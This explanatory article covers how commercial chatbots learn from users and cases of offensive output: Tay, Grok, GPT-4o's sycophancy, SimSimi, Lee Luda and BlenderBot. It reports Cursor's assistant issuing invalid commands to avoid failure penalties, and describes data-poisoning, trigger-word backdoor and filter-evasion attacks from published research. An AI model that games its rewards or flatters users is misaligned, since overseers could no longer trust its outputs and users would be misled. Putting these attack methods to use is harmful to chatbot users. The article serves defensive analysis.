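# Commercial AI chatbots: the security of systems that learn from users, and the harms of offensive output

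## What a chatbot product consists of, and how its users can change it

A commercial AI chatbot is a program that a company offers to the public for conversation. People type or speak to it in ordinary language, and it writes back. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which replies to people's posts on the social network X. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's users at 700 million in August 2025.

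Some users are hostile, and what they type can change what the chatbot later writes to them and, in some designs, to everyone else. The result, which the company publishes under its own name, is sometimes offensive output, meaning text that insults, threatens, sexually harasses or demeans people, or that endorses others doing so. How much a user can influence the chatbot in this way depends on how the company built the product.

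### The model and the software around it

A chatbot product is built around a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned "right", "around" or "back". Because several words can fit, the model picks among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

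Training sets the weights. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, checks its prediction of the next token against the real one, and shifts the weights slightly so that the real one becomes likelier. Over a vast amount of text, near-random guesses turn into good ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a chatbot these are conversations, and Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, write down exactly what fine-tuning does with them. Each example pairs a context $c$, the last few turns of a conversation, with a response $r$, the turn that came next. The software adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this sum as large as possible:

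$$\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here $M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response's $t$-th token, given the context and the preceding tokens. Training makes the response in each example more likely in similar conversations later. The formula has no term for whether the response is true or decent, so whoever picks the examples has to ensure that it is both.

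Companies often add a stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI described its version in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Users' approval can be one of these signals. Preference training is the general name for training on people's ratings in this way.

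The rest of the product is software around the model. It supplies the system prompt, the company's standing instructions for every conversation. It may keep a memory, which is a set of notes about each user that the model rereads in later conversations, and it may connect the model to tools such as web search or the user's email. It logs conversations and shows buttons for rating replies. It may also run classifiers, which are models that give a label or a score instead of a reply. A toxicity classifier scores text for offensiveness. If the product uses that score to decide what to block, the classifier is working as a filter.

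### One message, from arrival to training data

When someone asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit, the software puts the question into a context, which is all the text the model reads before it replies. The context contains, in order: the system prompt, any notes from memory (such as that the user rents in Leeds), the earlier turns of the conversation and the question. A filter may score the question before the model receives it. The model receives the context as one run of text and can process a stranger's words as instructions, a weakness that prompt injection exploits.

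If the chatbot has web search, the model may send a query, and the pages it retrieves are added to the context too. OpenAI notes in *Memory in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a location, to refine a search. The model then generates the reply token by token. The reply may pass through a second filter before it appears on the screen with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

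After a conversation ends, the company still has the log. King and colleagues read 28 policy documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly as they stood in May 2025. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose otherwise, but kept chats for three years if human reviewers had looked at them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a retention period of five years for users who allow training on their chats and 30 days for those who do not. OpenAI lets authorised staff open stored conversations for purposes that include user support, legal matters and model improvement, and it logs their access.

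All six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thinner, because its written policies did not mention the subject and King and colleagues relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Developers typically exclude business customers' chats from training. ChatGPT users can opt out, but OpenAI warns in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if a user who has opted out rates a reply, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Similarly, Anthropic may train on material that its business customers report through the thumbs buttons, though it does not otherwise train on their chats.

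So the landlord conversation may end up in a training set, after OpenAI or its competitor has tried to remove some personal details. OpenAI then runs automated tests on the retrained model, has staff try it, and tries it on a small number of users. If the model passes, OpenAI uses the new weights for all users.

### Five routes from a user's words to later replies

Users can change a chatbot's replies most directly through the conversation itself. Earlier turns stay in the context and shape the next reply without changing any weights. In a private chat this affects one person, but in a public thread the context includes several people's words, and all of them can read the reply. xAI had this problem in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. The company's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, was that lines in the system prompt about matching the tone of a post and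 keeping the reply engaging had led Grok to reinforce "any hate speech in the same X thread".

Memory carries text from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, and other people write much of the text in an inbox. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wants to remove information has to delete the chat, the saved memory and any file or email that contains the same information. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

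Retraining on logs has a much wider effect. Weeks and colleagues study dialogue-based learning, in which a company periodically fine-tunes a chatbot on its recent conversations with users. In the version they describe, only the user's turns go into the response slot of the formula above, because training the chatbot on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. The precaution makes sense, but it also means that a user who types abuse is writing the example answers the chatbot learns from. Weeks and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft soon withdrew from Twitter, as an example of this design failing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether today's large products are equally exposed. King and colleagues found that developers train on both users' inputs and the model's outputs, and that privacy policies often leave out essential details.

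Users can also influence a model by rating its text, without writing any themselves. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. But OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time and did not claim to have isolated the cause.

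Such an update can follow the feedback quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, retrains its coding assistant on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each version before releasing it.

The last route is test-time learning, in which the service updates weights on incoming text while the model is in use. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, set up such a service with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The base weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Beside them sits an adapter, a small set of extra weights $\phi$ that starts at zero in each session. The model answers query $q_t$ with the adapter as the previous turn left it, $\phi_{t-1}$, and the service then computes

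$$\phi_t = U(\phi_{t-1}, q_t)$$

where $U$ is a training step on the user's query alone. Each query therefore counts twice, once as a question and once as training data for the rest of the session. When the session ends, the service throws the adapter away. That reset is a design choice, and a company that let users share one adapter would be letting them change each other's replies.

| Route | Who it affects | How soon | How to undo it |
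|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation or public thread | In a private chat, that user; in a public thread, everyone who reads or joins it | The next reply | Start a new conversation; in public, delete the posts and correct the system prompt |
| Stored memory | That user, in later conversations | Often the next conversation, though updates can take time | Delete the memory and every source that contains the same information |
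| Retraining on logs | Everyone who uses the new version | The next retrained version (GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates in about a year) | Go back to an older version, or retrain without the data |
| Retraining on ratings | Everyone who uses the new version | The next retrained version; about five hours at Cursor's fastest | Go back to an older version, or retrain without the signal |
| Weights updated in use | That user, if each session has its own adapter; everyone who shares it, if not | The next reply | Discard the adapter, or restore an earlier copy |

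A company can quickly return to an older version of a model. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the worst of the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. But a rollback also discards any improvements in the update. Removing one person's data from a trained model is harder. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* says that when users opt out, their data stays in models the company has already trained and in any training run that has already begun.

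### From research system to product

A research group can mostly choose who talks to its system and what goes into the training data, and it can delete a run that goes badly. A company that opens the same system to the public gives up much of that control. It often does not know who its users are. Anthropic, for instance, barred users under eighteen but did not verify ages at sign-up, according to King and colleagues. A user can also be an automated program. The attackers in the experiments by Weeks and colleagues are automated agents that pose as users, so one person can run several.

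When a chatbot has many users, even rare faults appear often. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million users had one conversation, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would reach about 700 people. A popular chatbot also gives an attacker a large audience and a famous company to embarrass. Some attackers want to hurt a particular group. Weeks and colleagues describe how someone could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen phrase appears, to make the chatbot bully users who express certain political beliefs.

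Pressure also comes from inside the company, which wants users to keep coming back. Before the April 2025 release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

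### Security failures and safety failures

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. By these definitions, the ChatGPT episode of April 2025 would be a safety failure, because nobody attacked the system. Usage varies (the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety), but the narrower sense of safety is more useful for choosing a defence.

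Lin and colleagues show why with an example from computer networks. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to check whether noise on the line has garbled the message. The checksum is useless against a deliberate forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. Stopping a forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a toxicity filter that catches nearly all the abuse ordinary users type may do badly against a person who rewords abuse until it passes.

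The same offensive output can come from a safety failure or a security failure, and the person who receives it cannot tell which. A chatbot may learn abusive language from uncleaned conversation data with no attacker involved, which is a safety failure. It is a security failure if hostile accounts feed the chatbot abuse so that the next round of retraining will teach it to abuse other people.

Grok's offensive output of July 2025 is harder to classify. It included praise for Hitler and lasted 16 hours, according to *Grok’s Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025). Elon Musk, who heads xAI, described something like a security failure. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. xAI's apology put more weight on the company's own mistake. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update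 with outdated code that had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The longer explanation that Willison reproduced describes experiments with the system prompt that traced the behaviour to particular lines.

All of this is xAI's own account of its product. Still, the experiments are better evidence than Musk's remark, and they point mainly to a safety failure. xAI had told Grok to match the tone of whatever it was replying to, so an extremist post could set that tone whether or not its author had Grok in mind. The instruction also gave people a way to manipulate Grok deliberately. xAI's first response did not depend on the cause. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company began deleting the posts and said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

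## Deciding whether a chatbot should learn from its users

A chatbot has most of its conversations after its release. A company that never trains on them gives up its best evidence of what people ask, how they phrase it and which replies annoy them. Training on them is a form of online learning, which means changing a system after release with data from its users, either immediately or in periodic batches. The alternative is to pay people to write conversations, but every example costs money, and paid writers tend to choose different topics from real users. However, some real users try to make the chatbot write something vile, and a company that trains on user conversations will also train on theirs unless it takes steps to prevent this.

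### What learning from users has gained

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that collects its own training examples. After each message from the user, a classifier reads the conversation so far and estimates the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the software saves the user's message, along with the conversation before it, as an example of a good reply. If the estimate is lower, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said instead. The software saves the answer as a second kind of example, which is used to train the model to predict the correction a person would give. The researchers periodically retrain the model on everything collected so far.

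This chatbot chose its replies from a list instead of composing them, so the researchers could score how often it ranked the real human reply first among 20 candidates. Random guessing would score 5%. A version trained on 20,000 exchanges between people scored 30.3%, and adding 60,000 self-collected examples of each kind raised that to 39.7%. For a version trained on 131,000 human exchanges, the same addition raised the score only from 44.7% to 46.3%. The method therefore helped more when the developer started with less data.

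Training the chatbot on 20,000 corrections helped about as much as training it to imitate 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Training it on its own replies made it less accurate. Even when the researchers kept only the replies that users seemed to like, accuracy in the small-data version fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

The users in this experiment were paid workers told to chat naturally. Some did the job badly, but there is no sign that any tried to corrupt the chatbot. If they had, the satisfaction score would have been a poor defence, because a user who enjoys trading insults with a chatbot is satisfied, so the software would save the insults as examples to copy.

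Meta later tried learning from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that could search the web and keep notes on the person it was talking to. Meta put it on a public website in August 2022 for adults in the United States. Users could rate each reply with a thumb up or down, give a reason for a thumb down, and untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches. Its researchers wanted to discount trolls' contributions first, because they had found in tests that trolls could badly damage a model trained without screening.

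Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that from its launch until 17 November 2022 the site collected 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial by this test. Paid reviewers judged 23% of the human messages in the adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest.

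Xu and colleagues then compared ways of using this material on a small version of the model. They had trained a reward model (a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad) mainly on the paid reviewers' judgements, but also on users' ratings and existing safety datasets.

| What the researchers added to the training data | Replies that the reward model scored as good |
|---|---|
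| Nothing | 83.3% |
| Every message that users typed | 79.0% |
| Every reply that the chatbot gave | 84.2% |
| Only the replies that users had rated, as examples to copy or avoid | 85.1% |
| The chatbot's replies, sorted into good and bad by the reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, plus a second round on the improved model's own replies | 94.5% |

Every version below the first also included some public conversation datasets, which made almost no difference on their own. The researchers trained the model to avoid bad replies using a method called the Cringe loss, which makes each token of a bad reply less likely relative to another of the model's plausible choices at that point.

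Imitating users made this chatbot worse, although it had improved the self-feeding chatbot. The most likely reason is that the self-feeding chatbot learned from paid workers, while this one learned from anyone who visited the site. Xu and colleagues suggest that it also happened because they tested the chatbot's side of the conversation, and people's messages are a different kind of text. Either way, the gains came only after somebody had sorted the data.

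In this comparison, the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results, so the percentages probably overstate how well the method works. Paid reviewers provided better evidence when they judged the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x. They rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good, rising to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of training. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. But the reviewers only saw replies to conversations that the researchers had judged safe.

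Learning from good and bad replies did not help in hostile conversations. In the worst of them, the share of the small model's replies that passed a safety classifier fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after this training. Xu and colleagues suspect that some unsafe replies had been labelled good, and that the reward model's scores depended on too many things besides safety. The pass rate rose to 99.6% when they added examples that taught the model both to change the subject in unsafe conversations and not to do so in safe ones. The same classifier had helped to pick those examples, so human raters might have judged fewer of the replies safe.

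Meta also improved its filter by retraining the safety classifier on reviewed user conversations from the site. The classifier's F1 score on such conversations, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The comparison slightly understates the old classifier's performance, because it was already in use on the site, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had missed. Still, a company can use hostile users' messages to train its filter without training its chatbot on them.

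### Which products retrain on users, and how often

Among companies that publish a retraining schedule, Cursor is the fastest by a wide margin. It retrains its assistant as often as every five hours. It also has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

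Cursor's training signal is whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it is unlikely to be useful. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Speed matters here for a mathematical reason. The method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own recent behaviour, and once the weights change, the old data describe a model that no longer exists.

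The gains reported for the larger assistant are smaller. In Cursor's comparison, the share of its edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues also report that the assistant learned, without any attack by a user, to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid commands, so the assistant avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor found the fault and began counting such commands as failures.

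Companies that make general-purpose chatbots are vaguer about timing. OpenAI does not say how often it retrains ChatGPT on people's conversations. Anthropic has trained on consumers' chats by default only since 2025. People previously had to switch the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic (2025) applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats and gave existing users until 8 October to choose. Jain thinks most providers other than Cursor train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

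Cursor's experience may not apply to a chatbot that talks to the public. Programmers who accept a bad suggestion are left with broken code, so most of them have a reason to judge suggestions sincerely. They also judge only text that the model wrote, so nobody can make it imitate a slur by typing one.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to improve how its products understood conversation, and aimed the bot at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company was encouraged by XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which 40 million people used. Microsoft gave Tay a young woman's face as its profile picture and promised in its tagline that the bot would get smarter the more people talked to it. Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice president who later apologised for Tay, wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering,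 run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions.

Within 24 hours Tay had said the Holocaust was invented, insulted the game developer Zoe Quinn and endorsed putting Black people in concentration camps, according to the Future of Life Institute (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that many of the people who started these conversations came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day, saying it was "making some adjustments". On 25 March Lee apologised, and the BBC's *Tay* reported that the bot would stay off Twitter for the foreseeable future. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and the bot flooded its followers with repeated messages until the company took it down again.

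In his post, Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not explain what the attack was. The usual explanation is that Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". PCWorld reported that Tay also learned the repeated phrases and used them later, but attributed this claim only to what "many believe".

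These are very different faults. Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning, and a very simple program could do it. But a tweet produced this way looks just as bad in a screenshot, especially one that leaves out the request.

Tay also posted offensive tweets that were not repetitions. On launch day a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied by accusing Swift of daily rape. The reporter had not asked it to repeat anything, so Tay could produce offensive text without being told to. The exchange does not show where the text came from. Tay could have picked it up from users that day or from the material Microsoft trained it on before launch, or it could have combined familiar words into a new offensive sentence.

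Many accounts say that Tay got worse over the day, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it seems because the people talking to Tay changed too. A bot that had learned nothing would still have looked worse as the trolls arrived. Meta did not update BlenderBot 3 as people chatted, yet the model's replies were inappropriate 0.59% of the time in ordinary conversations and 2.4% of the time in adversarial ones.

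To prove that Tay learned its abuse from users, Microsoft would have to search its logs for a phrase that was absent from Tay's original data, that some users taught it, and that it later used with people who had never typed it. Even with the logs, tracing a reply to its cause might not be possible. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* argues that there is a fundamental limit to how well anyone can interpret what a machine-learning system has learned. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from users, and users got it to produce abuse, but how much of the abuse came from learning is not known. Tay is therefore a weaker example of the dangers of learning than its fame suggests.

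### SimSimi, Boyfriend Maker and Lee Luda

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot, is a clearer case because it openly lets users teach it. A user enters a message and a reply to it, and SimSimi can then give that reply to other people. In Thailand in 2012, users taught it obscenities and insults about politicians, and the company responded by filtering words. The filtering evidently did not solve the problem, because in Brazil in 2018 parents complained that SimSimi was sending sexual and threatening messages to children, and the company suspended the service there. Apple removed Boyfriend Maker, a dating game with a chatbot, from its App Store in 2012 after reports that the simulated boyfriends brought up sexual violence and paedophilia. Their replies also seem to have drawn on what other people had typed.

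The chatbot Lee Luda shows that the data can cause harm even when no hostile stranger supplies it. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Users soon published replies in which it expressed disgust at lesbians and demeaned Black and disabled people. Others boasted of getting it into sexual conversations. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021, about three weeks after launch.

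The company had built Lee Luda from private chats on the messaging service KakaoTalk, which people had uploaded to another of its apps, Science of Love, for an analysis of their relationships. The people who wrote those messages were talking to partners and friends, not trying to corrupt a chatbot, but what people write in private includes prejudice as well as names and addresses.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won in April 2021 (a little over 90,000 US dollars at the time). It found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Scatter Lab had relied on a phrase in the app's privacy policy about developing new services, but the commission decided that logging in to have their relationships analysed did not mean users had agreed to let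 their messages be used for a chatbot. The people they had exchanged those messages with had often never used the app.

A toxicity filter could have removed the remarks about lesbians, but it would not have caught an inoffensive sentence that reveals someone's address.

### Who was to blame for Tay

Microsoft said it had prepared for abuse of Tay but had not foreseen the attack that a group of people coordinated. Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", so he and his critics disagree only about whether Microsoft missed one attack or its whole approach was mistaken.

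Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft's approach to Tay was itself at fault. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software's code is fixed at release, and when something goes wrong, some people understand the code well enough to trace the fault to its cause. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers can't be confident about how it will behave. Nobody at Microsoft may have been able to predict the particular attack, but they could have predicted that Tay would surprise them. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky hold that releasing it anyway was reckless and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

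They had been making this argument since 2008, which supports their claim that the danger was foreseeable. They also argue that if staff had read Tay's tweets before publication during the first day, the public would have seen none of the abuse, and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding.

Microsoft could have afforded to have people read Tay's tweets before posting them, though this would have slowed the conversation. By press counts, Tay posted about 96,000 tweets before its removal. At ten seconds each, reading them would have taken about 267 hours, or about 33 people each working an eight-hour shift. Microsoft could also have let fewer people talk to Tay at first.

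The general argument is harder to assess. If most of the worst tweets came from "repeat after me", unpredictable learning did not cause them. The danger of a function that publishes a stranger's words under the company's name is predictable, and a tester could have found it in minutes. Microsoft would then look more careless than Miller and colleagues suggest, but Tay would also be poor evidence for their claim about learning software.

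Their definition is also too broad. It includes a chatbot that changes with every message, and arguably also one that a company retrains every few months and tests before each release. Between releases, the second chatbot's weights are as fixed as ordinary code. Its developers may not understand the weights, but they can test them and return to the previous version. The argument is strongest against systems that change faster than anyone can test them.

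Microsoft's testing deserves some sympathy because its user studies, though diverse, may have included few people who wanted the company to fail. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta tested it with a small group of users recruited through advertisements, and saw much less adversarial conversation than after the launch, when news coverage and social media brought different users. Xu and colleagues report that many of the later users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. By 2022 Meta could also learn from Tay, which its researchers cited. Microsoft had no such example when it launched Tay, though it had SimSimi's and knew what Twitter was like.

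The users who fed Tay Nazi slogans were responsible for attacking it, but this doesn't excuse Microsoft, which carelessly gave them a bot that would publish the results to everyone with nobody checking.

Miller and colleagues end with four demands on developers: a controlled environment for the first stage of learning, laws and review boards like those that oversee experiments on people, openness about what they don't know, and more testing and filtering than for ordinary software. They prefer a design like that of Candid, a social network whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the nasty ones. Nothing the software generated reached the public. Meta's retrained filter applies the same idea inside a chatbot.

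### How far the learning should reach

A company can prevent what a user types from affecting any later replies, or let it affect the rest of that conversation, that user's later conversations, or everyone's conversations, either at once or after a delay. The wider the effect, the more the company can gain from one helpful user and the more damage one hostile user can do.

A chatbot that does no learning at all treats each message as if it were the first. This suits a program that answers single questions, such as one that looks up opening hours, but it is frustrating in a conversation. The company's staff can still learn from users by reading the logs, and can then rewrite a help page or the system prompt, so a person decides what each complaint means.

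Learning within one conversation needs no extra work, since the model already processes the earlier turns. It lets the chatbot identify what a user means by "the blue one". In a private chat, the abuse a hostile user elicits is mostly seen only by him, though he can post a screenshot of it. Public threads like Grok's are much riskier because other people can read the replies.

Keeping separate memory notes for each user saves people from repeating themselves, which is worthwhile when they return often, as they do to a language tutor. Each user's notes affect only that user's conversations, so a troll can't use them to change someone else's lesson. The main argument against keeping notes is that they may contain errors or private information, and the user may not know they exist.

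Training in delayed batches has the best evidence for improving conversation itself. BlenderBot 3x gained about nine percentage points over three rounds, and between rounds the researchers could discard favourable examples from users who had also typed abuse. The delay lets a company sort the data, test the new version and keep the old one ready. The company also has to pay for this work, get consent that would satisfy a regulator, and deal with attackers who write messages intended for the training set, as Weeks and colleagues did in their experiments.

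The case for letting a public chatbot learn live for everyone, with no check between learning and release, is very weak. Live learning is faster, but the measured benefit of speed in conversation is small. Hancock and colleagues retrained a chatbot halfway through collecting corrections, so that the later corrections addressed its newer mistakes. It did 0.4 percentage points better than a chatbot that collected all its corrections at once. Using fresher examples of satisfied users' messages made no difference. Cursor has a stronger reason to hurry, because its training method needs fresh data, but even Cursor tests each version of its assistant before releasing it. A chatbot can also keep up with the news by searching the web, without changing its weights.

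### A worked choice: a shop's support bot

An online kitchen appliance shop might want a chatbot to handle questions about deliveries, returns and broken kettles, and expect 3,000 conversations a month.

The shop should first ask who knows the right answers. It sets the deadline for returning a kettle, and its database records where a parcel is. Customers aren't a reliable source for either, and some would profit from teaching the bot a more generous refund policy. So the bot should check the returns page and the order record each time, and customers' messages should not change them.

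A customer-support bot would learn little by copying its customers. Hancock et al. and Xu et al. both warn that imitating users makes sense only when the two sides of a conversation play similar roles. In a support chat, customers report problems and the bot is meant to help solve them, so a bot trained on customers' messages would learn to make complaints, such as those about late parcels, instead of handling them.

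The bot needs to remember the order number and what the customer has already tried during a conversation, but it needs to remember much less between conversations. Someone who contacts the shop twice a year gains almost nothing from a stored summary of their last complaint, and a family that shares an account might not want one. The shop could keep a preferred language in an ordinary account setting and do without free-text memory.

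That leaves the 3,000 conversations in the log. Suppose customers reject an answer in a tenth of them. Reading those 300 conversations at two minutes each takes ten hours a month, which one staff member can manage. That person corrects help pages, notes abuse that the filter missed and writes better answers to questions that keep coming up. If the shop later has a few thousand staff-written answers, it could fine-tune a model on them, with customers supplying only the questions, and test the result before release. There is no reason to do this in the first month, when fixing a help page is quicker and anyone can see what changed.

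The shop also has to check what its supplier does with the chats. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*, the default exemption from training for business customers also covers its API platform, which lets other companies' software use its models. The exemption does not cover personal accounts, so an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into one for help with the reply may be supplying training data the shop had decided to keep private.

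Customers know some things better than the shop's staff, such as which words customers use for the parts of a kettle. If dozens of them write "rubber ring" when the help page says "gasket", an employee can add "rubber ring" to the page's search terms. The bot can then find the page whichever term a customer uses. A troll could only suggest a silly word, which the employee would ignore.

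## Screening conversations before they are used for retraining

A company that retrains a chatbot on its logs turns each conversation into several training examples. In the pipeline that Weeks and colleagues built, a conversation has ten turns, five of them from the person. The software saves each of the person's messages as a response, with the three turns before it as the context. The chatbot's messages appear only in contexts.

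Suppose someone asks a chatbot for tips on running a half-marathon, the chatbot suggests three runs a week, and the person replies with an insult. The software saves the exchange about running as the context and the insult as the response to learn. After retraining, the chatbot is slightly more likely to insult a person who has said something polite. If the person sends a second insult, its context includes the first, so the chatbot also learns to answer abuse with abuse. An attacker can therefore influence the chatbot by sending it messages, without access to the company's servers or control over what the chatbot says.

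### How much abuse a retrained chatbot picks up

Microsoft published little technical detail about Tay, so Weeks and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this attack, which they call toxicity injection. They attacked two small chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a general language model with 140 million weights on 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a 400-million-weight version of Meta's original BlenderBot, which Meta had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality. No people took part in the test; other chatbots played the ordinary users, and automated agents played the attacker. Each retraining used 60,000 examples.

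In the indiscriminate version of the attack, the agent is abusive at every turn so that the chatbot learns to be abusive to everyone. The table shows the share of toxic replies after retraining, for attacks in which the agent's abuse came from a chatbot that the researchers had trained on toxic Reddit comments.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, polite messages | DD-BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
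|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

At 1%, a polite user would rarely notice anything, but a user who swears at the chatbot would get abuse back far more often than before. The true rates of toxic replies are probably higher, because the researchers' toxicity classifier, which they tuned to avoid false positives, missed about a third of toxic text.

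Abuse that fitted the conversation did more damage than abuse picked at random. When the agent used random abusive tweets, DD-BART's rate for polite messages at 30% poisoning was only 1.5%. This makes sense because a model can't learn much about when to produce a reply that is unrelated to its context.

BlenderBot resisted better than DD-BART, and Weeks and colleagues suspect this is because its training data was carefully chosen. That is plausible, but BlenderBot is also larger and differs in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

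The researchers also planted backdoors. The agent sends a harmless message containing a trigger word, waits for the chatbot's reply and then answers with abuse, so the training data has the trigger in the context and the abuse as the response to learn. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8% of polite messages that contained the trigger and 1.3% of those that didn't. On BlenderBot, the same method never raised the rate for messages with the trigger above about 8%. When the agent's insults were more repetitive, the rate rose to 70.6% with 10% of conversations poisoned and 99.5% with 30%. A company can find repetitive insults by searching for near-identical text, so the version that worked on BlenderBot was also easier to detect.

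### What filters do against an attacker who adapts

Weeks and colleagues then tested defences, all of which depend on a toxicity classifier. A training filter deletes toxic examples before retraining. The researchers tried this with their own classifier and with Perspective, a Google service that scores comments. Perspective caught only 17.3% of the attack at the threshold they describe as recommended, so they lowered the threshold. A double filter also screens the chatbot's output by generating 20 candidate replies and discarding the toxic ones. The third defence keeps the toxic examples but labels them, so that the company can ask the retrained model for "clean" replies.

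To evade screening, the attacker replaced words in each insult with synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged it. This required no access to the company's own filter. The figures below are DD-BART's rates of toxic replies with 30% of conversations poisoned.

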